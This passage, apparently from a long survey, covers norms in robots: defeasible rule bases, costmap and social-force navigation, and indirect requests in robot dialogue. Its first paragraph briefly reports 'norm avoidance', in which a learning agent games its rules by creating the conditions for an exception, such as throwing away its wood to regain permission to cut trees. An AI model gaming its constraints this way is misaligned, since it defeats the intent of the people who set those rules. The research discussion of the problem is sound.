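The thesis also identifies norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms, for example by creating the conditions for an exception. The merchant in the 2025 simulation is permitted to cut wood from trees only when it has no wood, so in principle it could throw its wood away to regain the permission. The simulation happens to discourage this by punishing the merchant for unloading goods away from the market. The more exceptions a rule base has, the more such opportunities a learning agent can find. Alcaraz proposes several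 remedies and compares them on small decision problems, including some where the agent could have reached its goal without breaking or avoiding any norm.

### Robot law with a learned world model

The facts in Pac-Man come straight from the game, but a robot has to derive them from its sensors. In September 2026, Waldner and colleagues tested defeasible rules in this harder setting. Their robot arm has a learned world model that uses a camera image to predict the result of a possible push of a cube. A small trained program called a probe reads the cube's position from the prediction, and the planner discards the push if that position is illegal. The planner looks up to three pushes ahead, carries out the first and then plans again.

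The sign turns yellow just after a run begins, which obliges the robot to take the cube to a check-in cell. If the cube arrives without having crossed the center, the sign turns green and the cube may cross the center. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the robot must stop.

A robot without laws obeyed the ban in about 11% of 400 runs, compared with 65% for the version that discards illegal pushes. That version also responded to the sign. When it could move the cube into the center, it did so in 7% of cases while the ban applied and in 54% while the sign was green.

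Most of the remaining violations came from perception errors. A robot with perfect information about the cube's position obeyed in 93% of runs. The prediction error averaged 3 centimeters, in cells about 13 centimeters wide, but the worst 1% of errors exceeded the width of a cell. Because of these errors, 68 of the 129 obligations to leave the center applied to a cube that wasn't there. Adding a 4-centimeter safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 89%, and the robot also completed its task more often.

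Waldner and colleagues also found that compliance depended on how they interpreted the law. The cube could count as "in" the center when its midpoint is inside or when any part of it is. For the ban on the center alone, the same runs are 95% compliant on the first reading and 66% on the second. The formula ¬in_cell(4) doesn't specify which reading to use, so an engineer has to decide.

The separate rule base made it easy to change the law during a run. In a second experiment, the sign lost its color and a new rule required the cube to return to its starting cell. When the rule changed, the cube was in the center in 152 of the 400 runs, often under a permission that had just ended. In 114 of those 152 runs, the compensatory duty to leave resulted in the cube being out of the center by the next step. Each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds.

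### Letting a later instruction win

In all these systems, a designer decides which norm is superior. A household robot that takes instructions from people would need a general method. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) list three common strategies with Latin names from law. *Lex specialis* prefers the more specific norm, *lex posterior* the more recent one, and *lex superior* the one from the higher authority. They reject *lex specialis* as a "red herring".

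Their argument depends on how norms pass between general and specific actions. A prohibition passes down: if you must not cook, you must not cook vegetables. An obligation passes up: if you must wear a helmet, you must wear head protection. But an obligation doesn't pass down, since "you must cook" doesn't oblige anyone to cook vegetables. Given these principles, a person's instructions have the following results:

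| Earlier instruction | Later instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You must cook | You must not cook vegetables | Both hold, so cook something else |
| You must not cook vegetables | You must help cook vegetables | Helping is obligatory, but the rest of the ban remains |
| You must help cook vegetables | You must not cook vegetables | Helping is forbidden |

Olson and colleagues point out that the norms in the first row do not conflict, because one can obey both. The specific norm seems to take precedence there, and would in either order. In the second and third rows, the same two norms do conflict, and the more recent one takes precedence each time. If the more specific norm took precedence instead, helping would be obligatory in both rows.

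The calculus is weakest on the case in the third row. Suppose someone tells a robot on Monday that it may enter the bedroom to bring medicine, and on Tuesday tells it to stay out of the bedroom. Under the calculus, the later ban cancels the permission, so the robot stops bringing the medicine. But the speaker may well have meant the exception to stand, and under a legal maxim, a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one. The robot can't tell from the order of the instructions alone what the speaker meant, so a careful robot would ask whether the exception still applies.

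The calculus also assumes a single speaker, so it doesn't address authority. Olson and colleagues support the calculus with proofs but don't test it on a robot. Olson later implemented it in Companion, a cognitive architecture, to guide the plans of a program called SocialBot. In one example, SocialBot refuses to tell Jan what Karli likes because Karli considers this impermissible.

### Orderings and weights

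A superiority relation can cancel an obligation, which a numerical weight can't do. When the sign is green, the robot arm has no duty to keep the cube out of the center, so entering isn't recorded as a violation. In the merchant's system, the ban on cutting wood still produces a punishment, and the permission offsets it with an equal reward. This produces the same behavior as canceling the ban, but a designer who changes one number must remember to change the other.

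An ordering of rules can also be partial. A superiority relation only has to avoid cycles, so a designer can rank two rules without comparing either with a third. If nobody has ranked two conflicting rules, the prover derives neither obligation, and the robot can treat this as a reason to stop or ask. Weights put all norms on one scale, which sets a trade-off between every pair, even pairs nobody has compared. A robot using weights would therefore choose the violation with the lower weight.

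The superiority relation applies only to rules whose conclusions contradict each other. Obligations to move north and to move east don't contradict each other, although Pac-Man can make only one move at a time, so the designer must add rules that make the incompatibility explicit. A planner that adds up penalties needs no such rules, because it can compare the total penalty for each available action even when every action violates an obligation.

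Weights can also represent amounts. A delivery robot might reasonably take a short cut through a closed corridor to prevent twenty late meals, but not to prevent one. If the corridor rule has absolute priority, the robot cannot take the short cut in either case. Pac-Man's rules likewise forbid a small risk of eating a ghost as firmly as a certainty, whereas a planner with weights, like the cleaning robot's, gives a penalty less weight when the violation is unlikely.

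When no action is compliant, the supervisor itself uses a numerical score to identify the lesser evil. The score gives every rule the same weight, so a designer who splits one norm into two rules may unintentionally double that norm's influence.

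## Social conventions as costs in robot navigation

Robot navigation software also puts norms on a numerical scale, usually without a rule base. When a delivery robot meets a person in a corridor, its planner uses a map that assigns a cost to every patch of floor and chooses the path with the lowest total. According to *SoGuDiff* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, planners have long added norms to this total as weighted terms. Most of these norms concern space, such as keeping a distance from people, passing on the right, and not moving between people who are talking.

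### The floor as a grid

Lu (2014), in *Contextualized Robot Navigation*, describes how this works in ROS (Robot Operating System), a software platform that many kinds of robot use. The map is a grid called a costmap. One planner searches it for the cheapest route to the goal. Another repeatedly turns the next stretch of the route into motor commands, using a smaller map of the robot's surroundings. Each cell contains a number:

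| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Free floor |
| 1–252 | The robot may cross this cell, at a cost |
| 253–254 | The robot would hit something |
| 255 | Unknown |

The values 253 and 254 are hard constraints, which no path may break, while the values from 1 to 252 are soft constraints, which make a path less attractive but still possible.

By default, the navigation software treats a person like a table and may drive the robot within a few centimeters of them. In a corridor, it keeps the robot in the middle until a collision seems imminent, so the person can't tell which side the robot will take.

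### Three norms as numbers

"Keep your distance" draws on proxemics, the study of how people use the space around them. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided this space into intimate, personal, social and public zones, with boundaries at roughly 0.45, 1.2 and 3.6 meters. Planners usually replace these steps with a smooth hill of cost centered on the person, in the shape of a Gaussian (a bell curve):

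f(x, y) = A exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

Here x and y give the position relative to the person, A is the height of the hill, and σ is its width. At a distance of σ the cost is 61% of A, and at 2σ it is 14%.

*COMPANION* (Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi, 2009) presents a planner that can combine any number of social conventions. Kirby's version of personal space joins two half-Gaussians, one in front of the person and one behind, so that the area of high cost can extend further forward. The planner minimizes a weighted sum of this cost and others, such as path length. According to Kirby's thesis on the same planner, *Social Robot Navigation* (2010), changing the weights changes the robot's behavior, and different cost functions can represent the conventions of different cultures.

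"Pass on the right" needs an asymmetric cost. Where people keep right, they pass each other left shoulder to left shoulder, so the designer adds cost on the other person's right-hand side, and the lowest-cost path then leads past their left. Lu also built a cost for corridors that slopes from 140 along the wall nearest the person to 20 at the opposite wall, which moves the robot aside early. This encodes a slightly different norm, because the robot takes whichever side the person has left free. If the person briefly steps across to avoid an obstacle, the robot starts to change sides too.

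A designer can represent the rule "don't walk between people who are talking" by adding cost to the space between the speakers. Barnaud, Morgado and colleagues tried two versions of this in *Proxemics models for human-aware navigation in robotics* (2014). In one, every point between the speakers has the same cost, min(p/d, 1), where d is the distance between the speakers and p is a parameter. With p = 0.6, the cost is 0.5 when they stand 1.2 meters apart and reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.6 meters. In the other, the cost is a Gaussian centered between the speakers.

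Barnaud and colleagues compared these models with an experiment from 1973, in which the psychologists Efran and Cheyne had two people hold a conversation in a corridor. They recorded whether each of 1,256 passers-by walked between the two speakers or behind one of them. The speakers stood between 0.61 and 1.37 meters apart, and more people walked between them when the gap was wider. With the best parameters, the models predicted the probability of walking between them with these errors:

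| Costs in the model | Error |
|---|---|
| Personal space only | 0.084 |
| Personal space and constant conversation cost | 0.084 |
| Personal space and Gaussian conversation cost | 0.083 |
| Constant conversation cost only | 0.230 |
| Gaussian conversation cost only | 0.283 |

Once the model included personal space, adding a cost for the conversation made almost no difference. Barnaud and colleagues suggest that a robot may therefore not need to detect conversations, which is a difficult perception problem. They leave open whether this holds for larger groups or for people standing farther apart. A robot that relied on personal space alone would often comply with the norm without representing it. It would treat two silent strangers facing each other the same as two friends talking, and it would do little to protect a conversation across a wide lobby.

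### The weight at which the robot goes round

Suppose a person stands in a wide hall, directly on the robot's route. Each cell is 10 centimeters wide, and the Gaussian has a σ of 50 centimeters, or 5 cells. The planner also adds a fixed cost P for every cell on the path to favor short routes. In ROS, P was 50 by default. The robot can drive straight on, or it can move 80 centimeters to the side, drive past the person and move back. The detour is 16 cells longer, which adds 16 × 50 = 800 to the path's cost.

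Adding up the Gaussian along the straight path gives A × σ√(2π), or 12.53A. Along the detour, each value is exp(−8²/(2 × 5²)) = 0.278 times as large, so the sum is 3.48A. The two paths cost the same when

12.53A = 800 + 3.48A, so A = 88.4

| Height of the Gaussian (A) | Extra cost, straight on | Extra cost, detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 752 | 1,009 | Straight on |
| 80 | 1,003 | 1,079 | Straight on |
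| 100 | 1,253 | 1,148 | Detour |
| 150 | 1,880 | 1,323 | Detour |

The calculation follows Lu's analysis, which leaves out the person's body and assumes the robot moves only along the rows and columns of the grid. A real robot treats the person's body as a hard obstacle, so the "straight" path is the one that just misses the person. If the planner also allows diagonal moves, detours are shorter, and Lu estimates that the choice would change at an A of about 36.

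Lu shows that the robot's choice between driving straight and detouring depends only on the ratio P/A and switches abruptly at a ratio of about 0.57, whatever the width of the Gaussian. In this example, the robot drives straight on until A reaches 88.4 and then passes at 80 centimeters. No value of A makes it pass at 40 centimeters, so a designer who wants that distance has to narrow the Gaussian as well. In one of Lu's simulations, raising P from 55 to 56 turned a wide detour into a path straight through the person's position.

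Raising the cost further to make a robot more polite can also send it straight at people. In tests with ROS and a real person, Lu found that the path moved outward as A increased, but at very high values it again passed as close as possible. In a corridor, a tall or wide Gaussian adds so much cost to the longer path that moving aside no longer lowers the total.

### Forces instead of a map

The social force model produces similar behavior without searching for a path. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, describe a walker's motion as if forces were pushing on it. The forces stand for the walker's motives. One pulls the walker toward the speed and direction they want:

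F = (v₀e − v) / τ

Here v₀ is the desired speed, e the desired direction, v the present velocity and τ the time the walker takes to adjust, set at half a second. Other people and walls exert a repulsive force on the walker that weakens exponentially with distance. Around a moving person, the lines of equal force are ovals that reach ahead to where the person will be in two seconds. The model gives half weight to whatever is behind the walker.

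With Helbing and Molnár's parameters, a person standing still at distance r pushes the walker away with an acceleration of 7 exp(−r/0.3) meters per second squared, which is 0.25 at one meter and 1.3 at half a meter. A stationary walker who wants to move at the average speed of 1.34 meters per second has a forward acceleration of 1.34/0.5 = 2.68. A walker heading straight at the person would stop about 29 centimeters away, where the two accelerations balance, because nothing pushes the walker sideways. The full model includes random fluctuations, which would move the walker off this straight line.

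The simulations produced conventions that nobody had programmed. On a walkway 10 meters wide, people going in opposite directions sorted themselves into about four lanes, and at a narrow door the two groups took turns. A robot that moved by these forces could join a lane without a norm about lanes. But the forces don't favor either side, so a robot that should keep right needs an extra term.

Some systems represent the norm as a cost only during training. The News Courier's *On Your Left! Adept new robot rolls sociably with pedestrians* reports that an MIT team rewarded a simulated robot for keeping right in a hallway and penalized it for keeping left. The designer still chooses a cost, but after training that cost is no longer a separate number that someone can change.

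### Hard limits and the frozen robot

Making personal space a hard constraint can leave a robot with no path through a narrow corridor. The corridor in Lu's user study, described below, was about 150 centimeters wide, and the robot was 67 centimeters wide. If a person takes up 50 centimeters, about 33 remain between them when both keep to the walls. A hard rule to stay 45 centimeters away, at the edge of Hall's intimate zone, would force the robot to stop or turn back, while a soft cost would let it pass.

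The same thing can happen when the robot's only rule is to avoid collisions. Many planners predict where each person might go and keep the robot out of all those places. Suppose someone walks along one wall of that corridor and might drift toward the other at up to 30 centimeters per second. After 1.1 seconds, their possible positions leave less than the 67 centimeters the robot needs. In a crowd, the predictions soon cover every route and the robot stands still, although a person in its place would walk through easily. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Better sensors don't fully solve it, because the planner doesn't account for how people make room for each other. A planner that predicts how people will respond to the robot can find a way through.

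Such predictions take time to compute. In Robohub's *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct*, Everett of the MIT team says a robot that works out everyone's path in advance is "just going to be parked" while a person walks past. Simple reactive methods are faster, but a robot that uses them tends to either collide with people or avoid them excessively.

Other methods reduce overcaution with less computation. The planner in *Viewing Robot Navigation in Human Environment as a Cooperative Activity* (2017) applies a safety cost only around the times when the robot and the person would be at the relevant points on their paths, so the robot can cross a spot that the person will reach later. Another cost discourages the robot from driving straight at someone and slows it down when it is very close to a person.

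Many designs combine the two kinds of constraint, with hard limits for collisions and soft costs for manners. *Socially Acceptable Bipedal Robot Navigation via Social Zonotope Network Model Predictive Control* (2024) does this for a walking robot. The planner learns a socially acceptable path and treats straying from it as a cost rather than a hard limit, so that safety has priority. The drawback of a soft norm is that other costs can outweigh it. If the only other route is long enough, the robot will drive between two people in conversation.

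### Layers, places and emergencies

A single grid makes it hard to change costs with context. Suppose a cell has a value of 140, of which 60 comes from a person nearby and 80 from the rule about corridor sides. When the person leaves, the software needs to subtract 60, but the grid contains only the sum. Lu, Hershberger and Smart (2014), in *Layered costmaps for context-sensitive navigation*, solve this by giving each source of costs its own layer.

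The software rebuilds the combined map in two passes. It first checks each layer in turn to find which area has changed, then has each layer write its values into that area in a fixed order. A layer may add its value to the existing one, replace it, or keep the larger of the two. This choice affects behavior. For example, where two people's personal spaces overlap and each has a value of 60, adding gives 120 and taking the maximum gives 60.

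Switching a layer on or off is the closest thing here to norm activation. Lu describes layers for personal space, for corridors and for "caution zones" such as kitchens, which the robot enters only if it has no better route. Another layer lowers the cost of paths that people often take. Lu expected the next challenge to be giving the right layers priority at the right time, which the layered costmap itself doesn't do.

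Some changes of context need only a change in the numbers. In the example above, a robot with A = 100 takes the detour. If it is carrying a defibrillator to an emergency, the designer could double P, because each cell of delay matters more. The robot would then switch to the detour at A = 177 instead of 88, so it would go straight on. Raising the cost of all travel is a blunt method, though, because it also reduces the relative cost of entering a caution zone.

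In a queue, a personal-space cost may keep the robot from pushing between people who stand close together, but keeping it out of larger gaps requires a separate cost. These costs only mark where the robot should not drive. A robot that is there to collect an order also needs a goal to go to the end of the line and wait its turn.

Such details matter in hospitals. Lu cites a long-term study by Mutlu and Forlizzi of a delivery robot that bumped into people and made some of them feel "disrespected". The problems persisted after up to three years.

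Programmers usually set the costs by trial and error. Lu complains that researchers publish the values that worked and leave out those that led to disastrous behavior. Designers can also fit costs to data, as Barnaud and colleagues did, or learn the weights from human demonstrations. A project at Oregon State University planned to let residents decide, which would still leave visitors without a say. A resident would click on a child's room on a floor plan and mark it as private from 1 to 3 p.m.

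### Tests with people

Lu tested the sloping corridor cost with 30 participants, who carried boxes along a 17-meter hallway while a robot came toward them. The robot used either standard or social navigation, and either looked at the person occasionally or did not. Lu expected people to walk faster past a robot that used social navigation or looked at them, but neither behavior made a statistically significant difference to walking speed (p = 0.43 for navigation and 0.27 for gaze). The questionnaire also showed no effect.

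The clearest result was that people walked faster when the robot was parked (1.25 meters per second) than when it was moving (1.18). The study was too small to rule out a benefit from the social costs. By Lu's calculation, it had only about a 20% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. A later chapter of the thesis states that the corridor layer made people behave more effectively, citing an earlier paper that also used other measures, but the thesis's own analysis doesn't support that claim.

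Kirby's thesis also includes a hallway study with a robot named Grace. People interpreted the robot's behavior according to human social norms and attributed different personalities to it depending on how socially it behaved. These results are some evidence that people recognize conventions in a robot's path, even though the robot represents them only as costs.

The shape of personal space around a robot is also uncertain, because much of the theory comes from how people behave with each other. In *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021) found few experiments on how a robot can comfortably avoid a person. They ran two, in which a humanoid and a non-humanoid robot passed people on different sides and at different distances.

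Comparing planners is even harder. Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues (2025) report in *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* that researchers have not agreed on how to benchmark social navigation. Simulators that replay recordings of real pedestrians have realistic movement, but the recorded people can't step aside for the robot. Path length and closest approach are easy to measure, but a planner that minimizes a cost for closeness will score well on closest approach whether or not people feel comfortable.

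### Vision-language models that choose the path

A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can judge a scene for which nobody has written a cost. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) combines such a model with a costmap in three steps:

1. The robot detects people, predicts their movements over a short period and adds the predictions to the costmap along with the obstacles.
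2. A planner generates several paths that avoid collisions.
3. The model rates how well each path complies with social norms, as a stand-in for the average person, and the robot takes the path with the highest rating.

The costmap handles collisions and part of the penalty for passing close to people, while the model handles norms that depend on the situation. The model might recognize a queue or a group posing for a photograph without a costmap layer for either. But it can only choose among the paths it receives, so if all of them cut through the queue, the robot will take the one the model rates least rude. The norms of the "average person" may also be wrong for a particular hospital or country.

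*SoGuDiff* describes another recent method, which scores possible actions against a model's answer to a written prompt. A designer can reword the prompt for a different convention. *SoGuDiff* itself uses costs only to produce training examples. Its planner learns from demonstrations labeled along four style dimensions based on social conventions. The style can then vary continuously, without a fixed set of weights or a new prompt for each convention.

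### What a cost leaves out

A cell may have a cost of 100 because it is close to a person, in a kitchen or on the wrong side of a corridor. The planner treats all three cases alike, so the robot cannot explain its choice of path from the total cost alone. The cleaning robot with weighted norms also adds up penalties, but each penalty belongs to a formula that the robot can cite.

Costs also make it hard to distinguish rude behavior from forbidden behavior. Suppose a robot must stay out of a private office. If the office has a soft cost, the robot will drive through it whenever the way round is long enough. If the designer uses a value of 253, the office becomes equivalent to a wall, and the robot can't enter even to reach someone who has collapsed. No single value can represent a rule that the robot may enter only in an emergency. The costmap also represents time poorly. Lu points out that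 a closed door that is about to open looks the same as one that will stay shut.

The best argument for costs is that a robot can update its map and plan again many times while a person approaches. With layered costmaps, a new norm also needs only a new layer. ROS navigation was already running on dozens of types of robot in 2014, and its developers adopted layered costmaps as the default. Helbing and Molnár argue that people's own reactions when walking are mostly automatic, so a method without explicit reasoning may suit norms about walking better than it would suit a promise or a duty of care.

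The software could even use layers to recover some of the lost reasons. If someone asks why the robot took a detour, the software could plan the route again with one layer switched off. If the new route goes straight on, that layer caused the detour, and its name (such as "personal space") would be a short but truthful answer.

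## Indirect requests and politeness norms in robot dialogue

Politeness discourages people from giving robots blunt orders, so they may phrase a request as a question or a statement. Linguists call such utterances indirect speech acts. For example, "Can you bring the toolbox?" is literally a question about the robot's abilities, and "I could use a coffee" is literally a statement about the speaker. A robot that processes only the literal meaning will answer "Yes, I can" to the first and acknowledge the second, without bringing either item.

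A robot needs politeness norms both to work out what a speaker wants and to phrase its own requests. It can't treat every polite phrase as a command, because a technician testing a repaired arm who asks "Can you lift the toolbox?" may want only a yes or no. Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues, in *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation*, analyzed utterances of this kind, whose most likely meaning switches between literal and indirect when the situation changes slightly.

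Robots can interpret indirect speech in two ways. The idiomatic approach stores conventional phrases with their usual meanings, which is fast. The inferential approach works out what plan the speaker might have, which takes more computation but can handle unfamiliar wording. *A Hybrid Architectural Approach to Understanding and Appropriately Generating Indirect Speech Acts* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2013) combines the two. In one example, a robot asks Bob whether he knows where the mailroom is, and Bob says "Follow me." This doesn't answer the question, but the planner can find a plan in which following Bob gets the robot to the mailroom. If Bob's response fits no plan the robot knows, the robot concludes that he has misunderstood its goal.

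### From an utterance to an intention

The idiomatic approach is where norms take the form of explicit rules. Briggs, Williams, Scheutz and their co-workers attach a belief interval to each rule that leads from an utterance u and a context C to an intention i:

u ∧ C ⇒[α, β] i

The utterance consists of its type (such as question, statement or instruction), speaker, hearer, literal content, and modifiers such as "please" or "now". "Can you bring the toolbox?" would be a yes-no question from the speaker to the robot, and its literal content would be the robot's ability to bring the toolbox.

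Williams, Briggs and colleagues (2015), in *Going Beyond Literal Command-Based Instructions*, built such rules into DIARC and ran them on a robot in a search-and-rescue scenario. A man named Jim tells the robot, "Commander Z needs a medical kit." Jim may want the robot to bring the kit, or he may want to know where to find one so that he can bring it himself. The rules decide between these by rank:

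- If Jim considers the robot his subordinate, he wants it to bring the kit and is not asking where kits are.
- If Jim considers himself the robot's subordinate, he wants to know where a kit is and is not telling the robot to bring one.

The condition concerns what Jim believes about rank, because his intention depends on how he sees the situation. A visitor who wrongly thinks he is in charge is still making a request. DIARC's separate checks on authority and permissibility address whether the robot should obey.

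If the robot has heard the sentence clearly, it arrives at these intervals:

| Speaker | Wants the robot to bring the kit | Wants to know where a kit is |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | [0.88, 0.95] | [0.05, 0.12] |
| Subordinate | [0.05, 0.12] | [0.88, 0.95] |
| Stranger, rank unclear | [0.47, 0.67] | [0.33, 0.54] |

The robot brings the kit to Commander Z when the supervisor speaks, but tells the subordinate that there is one in the break room. The published figures are hard to reproduce. The paper's formula multiplies the beliefs in the utterance, the context and the rule. For the supervisor, this gives 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.61, but the published figure is 0.88. The only other rule about bringing the kit counts against doing so, so the higher figure must come from a step the paper doesn't show.

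### When the robot asks what someone meant

With the stranger, neither reading is clearly right, so the robot asks whether Jim wants to know where to find a kit or wants the robot to bring one. It decides to ask by computing a measure λ from each interval:

λ = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p = β / (1 + β − α)

The measure runs from 0 for complete uncertainty to 1 for certainty, and the robot asks if λ is below 0.1. Some intervals, the first four of them from the demonstration, give these results:

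| Interval | Width | λ | Does the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.88, 0.95] | 0.07 | 0.49 | No |
| [0.47, 0.67] | 0.20 | 0.01 | Yes |
| [0.52, 1.00] | 0.48 | 0.09 | Yes |
| [0.55, 1.00] | 0.45 | 0.11 | No |
| [0.50, 0.50] | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A wide interval makes a question more likely, but its position matters too. The stranger's interval is less than half as wide as [0.55, 1.00], yet it triggers a question because it lies near the middle of the scale. Any interval centered on 0.5 gives λ = 0, whatever its width. The measure therefore does not distinguish having no evidence from having mixed evidence, a difference belief intervals are meant to preserve. This does little harm here, since Jim can say what he meant in either case.

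The robot also applies the test before it uses any rule. If noise leaves it with an interval of [0.31, 0.81] for the sentence itself, it first asks whether Jim said that Commander Z needs a kit. The rule base has eight rules, and Williams and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, not an evaluation.

A clarifying question can itself break a norm. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes a robot that is told to punch "the student" when there are two. If the robot asks which one, it implies that it would be willing to punch at least one of them, and refusing afterwards to punch one student doesn't rule out punching the other. In earlier studies that the paper cites, people who had watched such an exchange believed more strongly that the robot would consider the act permissible. A robot should therefore check whether every reading of an order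 is forbidden before it asks which one the speaker meant.

### Choosing the robot's own words

The same rules can run backwards, from an intention to a sentence. Suppose the robot wants a subordinate to bring Commander Z a medical kit. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find every rule whose conclusion matches the intention.
2. Score the utterance in each rule by multiplying the beliefs in the intention, the context and the rule.
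3. Run each candidate forwards through the rules, and lower its score if it would also imply something the robot thinks is false.
4. Say the sentence with the highest score.

Before the third step, the eight rules from the demonstration would give these scores:

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| "I want you to bring Commander Z a medical kit." | 0.95 |
| "Bring Commander Z a medical kit." | 0.90 |
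| "Commander Z needs a medical kit." | 0.80 at most |

The robot would choose the first, which is a little softer than an order but hardly courteous. The score measures how reliably the hearer will understand the sentence, so the robot picks a polite form only if convention has made it at least as clear as a blunt one.

The earlier system of Briggs and Scheutz represents politeness directly. Each rule has a number for how far its utterance threatens the hearer's social standing, for example by presuming authority over them. The context sets an upper limit, and the robot chooses the most direct sentence within that limit. In the example, Alice supervises Bob and wants the floor swept, and the robot has to ask him:

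| Robot's position | Workplace norm | What the robot says |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's supervisor | Be direct | "Sweep the floor." |
| Bob's supervisor | Be polite | "Can you sweep the floor?" |
| Bob's co-worker | Either | "Alice wants the floor swept." |

The limit on social threat explains the difference between the first two sentences. The third comes from the planner, which searches for something to say that will give Bob a reason to sweep. Bob is obliged to act on a supervisor's wishes but not a co-worker's, so the robot tells him what Alice, his supervisor, wants.

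The design is clear but coarse. The system gives commands a high threat value and questions and statements a low one, so "You will sweep the floor now" might pass as polite because it is a statement. It also treats "Can you sweep the floor?" as presumptuous from a co-worker, although colleagues often ask each other for help this way. Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated these choices but didn't test whether people agreed with them.

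### How people talk to robots

Robots need this machinery only if people make indirect requests of them instead of giving direct orders. *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!* (Williams, Thames and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do. Each of 49 participants made three requests of a small wheeled robot, which a hidden person controlled. Some ordered courses in a mock restaurant, and others told the robot which towers of cans to knock down. In each setting, the robot either understood indirect requests or took them literally. If a participant said "I need a salad", for example, the literal robot replied with the paper's title and asked for the order again.

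Of 295 utterances about the task, 52% were indirect, and 69% of participants used at least one indirect utterance. On average, 75% of a person's utterances were indirect in the restaurant, compared with 16% in the demolition task. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) also found that people phrase directives to robots indirectly, especially in settings with strong conventions, but their paper includes an early analysis of the same restaurant data, so the two findings are not fully independent.

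People used indirect requests even with the robot that didn't understand them, but the median share was 40%, compared with 100% for the robot that did. The median number of utterances needed to finish the task rose from four to six. One participant made about ten indirect requests for water before "My order is water" worked, then used the same wording for the cake and the noodles.

The 2018 paper explicitly declines to conclude that people insist on being polite to robots that can't understand politeness. Nobody had told the participants what the robot could understand, and they tended to keep any wording that worked. They might never have tried an indirect request if they had been warned at the start. The sessions were also short, so they don't show how people would speak to the robot after a month.

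Participants gave direct commands a median appropriateness rating of 10 out of 10, with no significant difference between the restaurant and the demolition task. A norm is something people both practice and demand, so indirectness toward the restaurant robot looks more like a habit carried over from speaking to human waiters. The robot still has to understand indirect requests, because a habit affects what people say as much as a norm does.

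*Can you pass that tool?* (Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment on working together rather than ordering. In it, 36 people assembled foam bricks, sorted cubes and polished a prism with TIAGo, a mobile robot with a head, a torso and an arm. Two experimenters secretly controlled the robot. One moved its arm from behind a one-way mirror, and the other chose its replies while sitting beside it, posing as a safety monitor. People whose robot understood indirect requests gave significantly higher ratings for the fluency of the teamwork, working toward a shared goal, and trust in the robot's performance. When asked why they used indirect requests, participants most often mentioned politeness, and one said that "Can you …?" gives a teammate the option to refuse.

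Other requests in that experiment had little to do with politeness. For example, "And the last one" meant that the robot should turn the prism to its last unpolished face. Only someone following the task could know this, and a rule that always gave the phrase this meaning would be wrong in almost any other setting.

### Learning the intervals from people

Programmers at first chose the belief intervals by intuition. In 2020, Wen and colleagues learned them from people's judgments, using the algorithm that had learned permissions for the library. They illustrate the aim with the sentence "I could use some water", for which they made up these intervals:

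| Context | Wants the hearer to know they are thirsty | Wants the hearer to fetch water |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to waiter in a restaurant | [0.2, 0.3] | [0.9, 1.0] |
| Training partners at a gym | [0.75, 0.95] | [0.35, 0.65] |

In the first experiment, 163 online participants read sentences about noodles, such as "Could I have some noodles?", and said what the speaker might mean. Their answers contained 25 different intentions. In the second, 37 people on a college campus judged five of the sentences. Each person imagined two of four situations, which combined a place (a restaurant or a friend's house) with a role (working as a waiter or not), and selected every plausible meaning from a list of six.

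Five sentences, six meanings and nine ways of specifying the context (none, place, role, or both) make 270 candidate rules. The more specific the context, the less data there was: 74 sets of answers for a rule without context, but only about 18 for one that specified both place and role. These are the learned intervals for "Can you get some noodles?" said to a waiter:

| The speaker wants | People who agreed | Interval |
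|---|---|---|
| the hearer to get them noodles | 84% | [0.57, 0.84] |
| to order noodles | 62% | [0.45, 0.72] |
| the hearer to buy them noodles | 43% | [0.34, 0.61] |
| the hearer to know they are hungry | 43% | [0.31, 0.58] |
| permission to have noodles | 27% | [0.19, 0.46] |
| the hearer to cook noodles | 27% | [0.02, 0.29] |

The last two meanings had equal support but ended up with quite different intervals, probably because the algorithm gives recent answers more weight, so the result depends on the order in which people took part. The interval in the top row gives a λ of about 0.08, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so a robot waiter would ask a customer what "Can you get some noodles?" meant, even though 84% of people agreed on the answer.

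A designer must also decide which rules to keep. Keeping those whose intervals are centered above 0.5 leaves 115 rules, and raising the cutoff to 0.81 leaves six. The higher cutoff should leave fewer doubtful rules, but it also removes the rule for "Can you get some noodles?". All six remaining rules lead to the conclusion that the speaker wants the hearer to get noodles, and three of them concern "Will you get me some noodles?". One of those three applies in every context, so the other two (for hearers who aren't waiters and for places other than restaurants) add almost nothing. The six rules therefore capture very little about context, even though rules of this form were meant to capture it.

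The study covered one dish and five phrasings, and no robot used the results. Wen and colleagues recognize that people had to supply the candidate meanings and that a working robot would need to propose new ones and keep learning from ordinary conversation.

### What rules add to a language model

Language models learn what people usually mean by "Can you …?" from their training text, not from hand-written rules. Recent tests therefore focus on harder cases. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo et al., 2025) tested models on Korean sentences that were meant literally in one conversation and indirectly in another. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, which is now several generations old, chose the right meaning about 72% of the time.

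In a test closer to a robot's situation, *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, August 2026) gave eight models an image of a scene, an indirect request and four possible intentions. The models had to judge from the image who the people were, how they were related and who had power over whom. Performance fell as the requests became less direct, even for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Most models did worse in Korean than in English, but two with Korean-specific training did about as well or slightly better in Korean. This suggests that models have to learn these conventions for each community.

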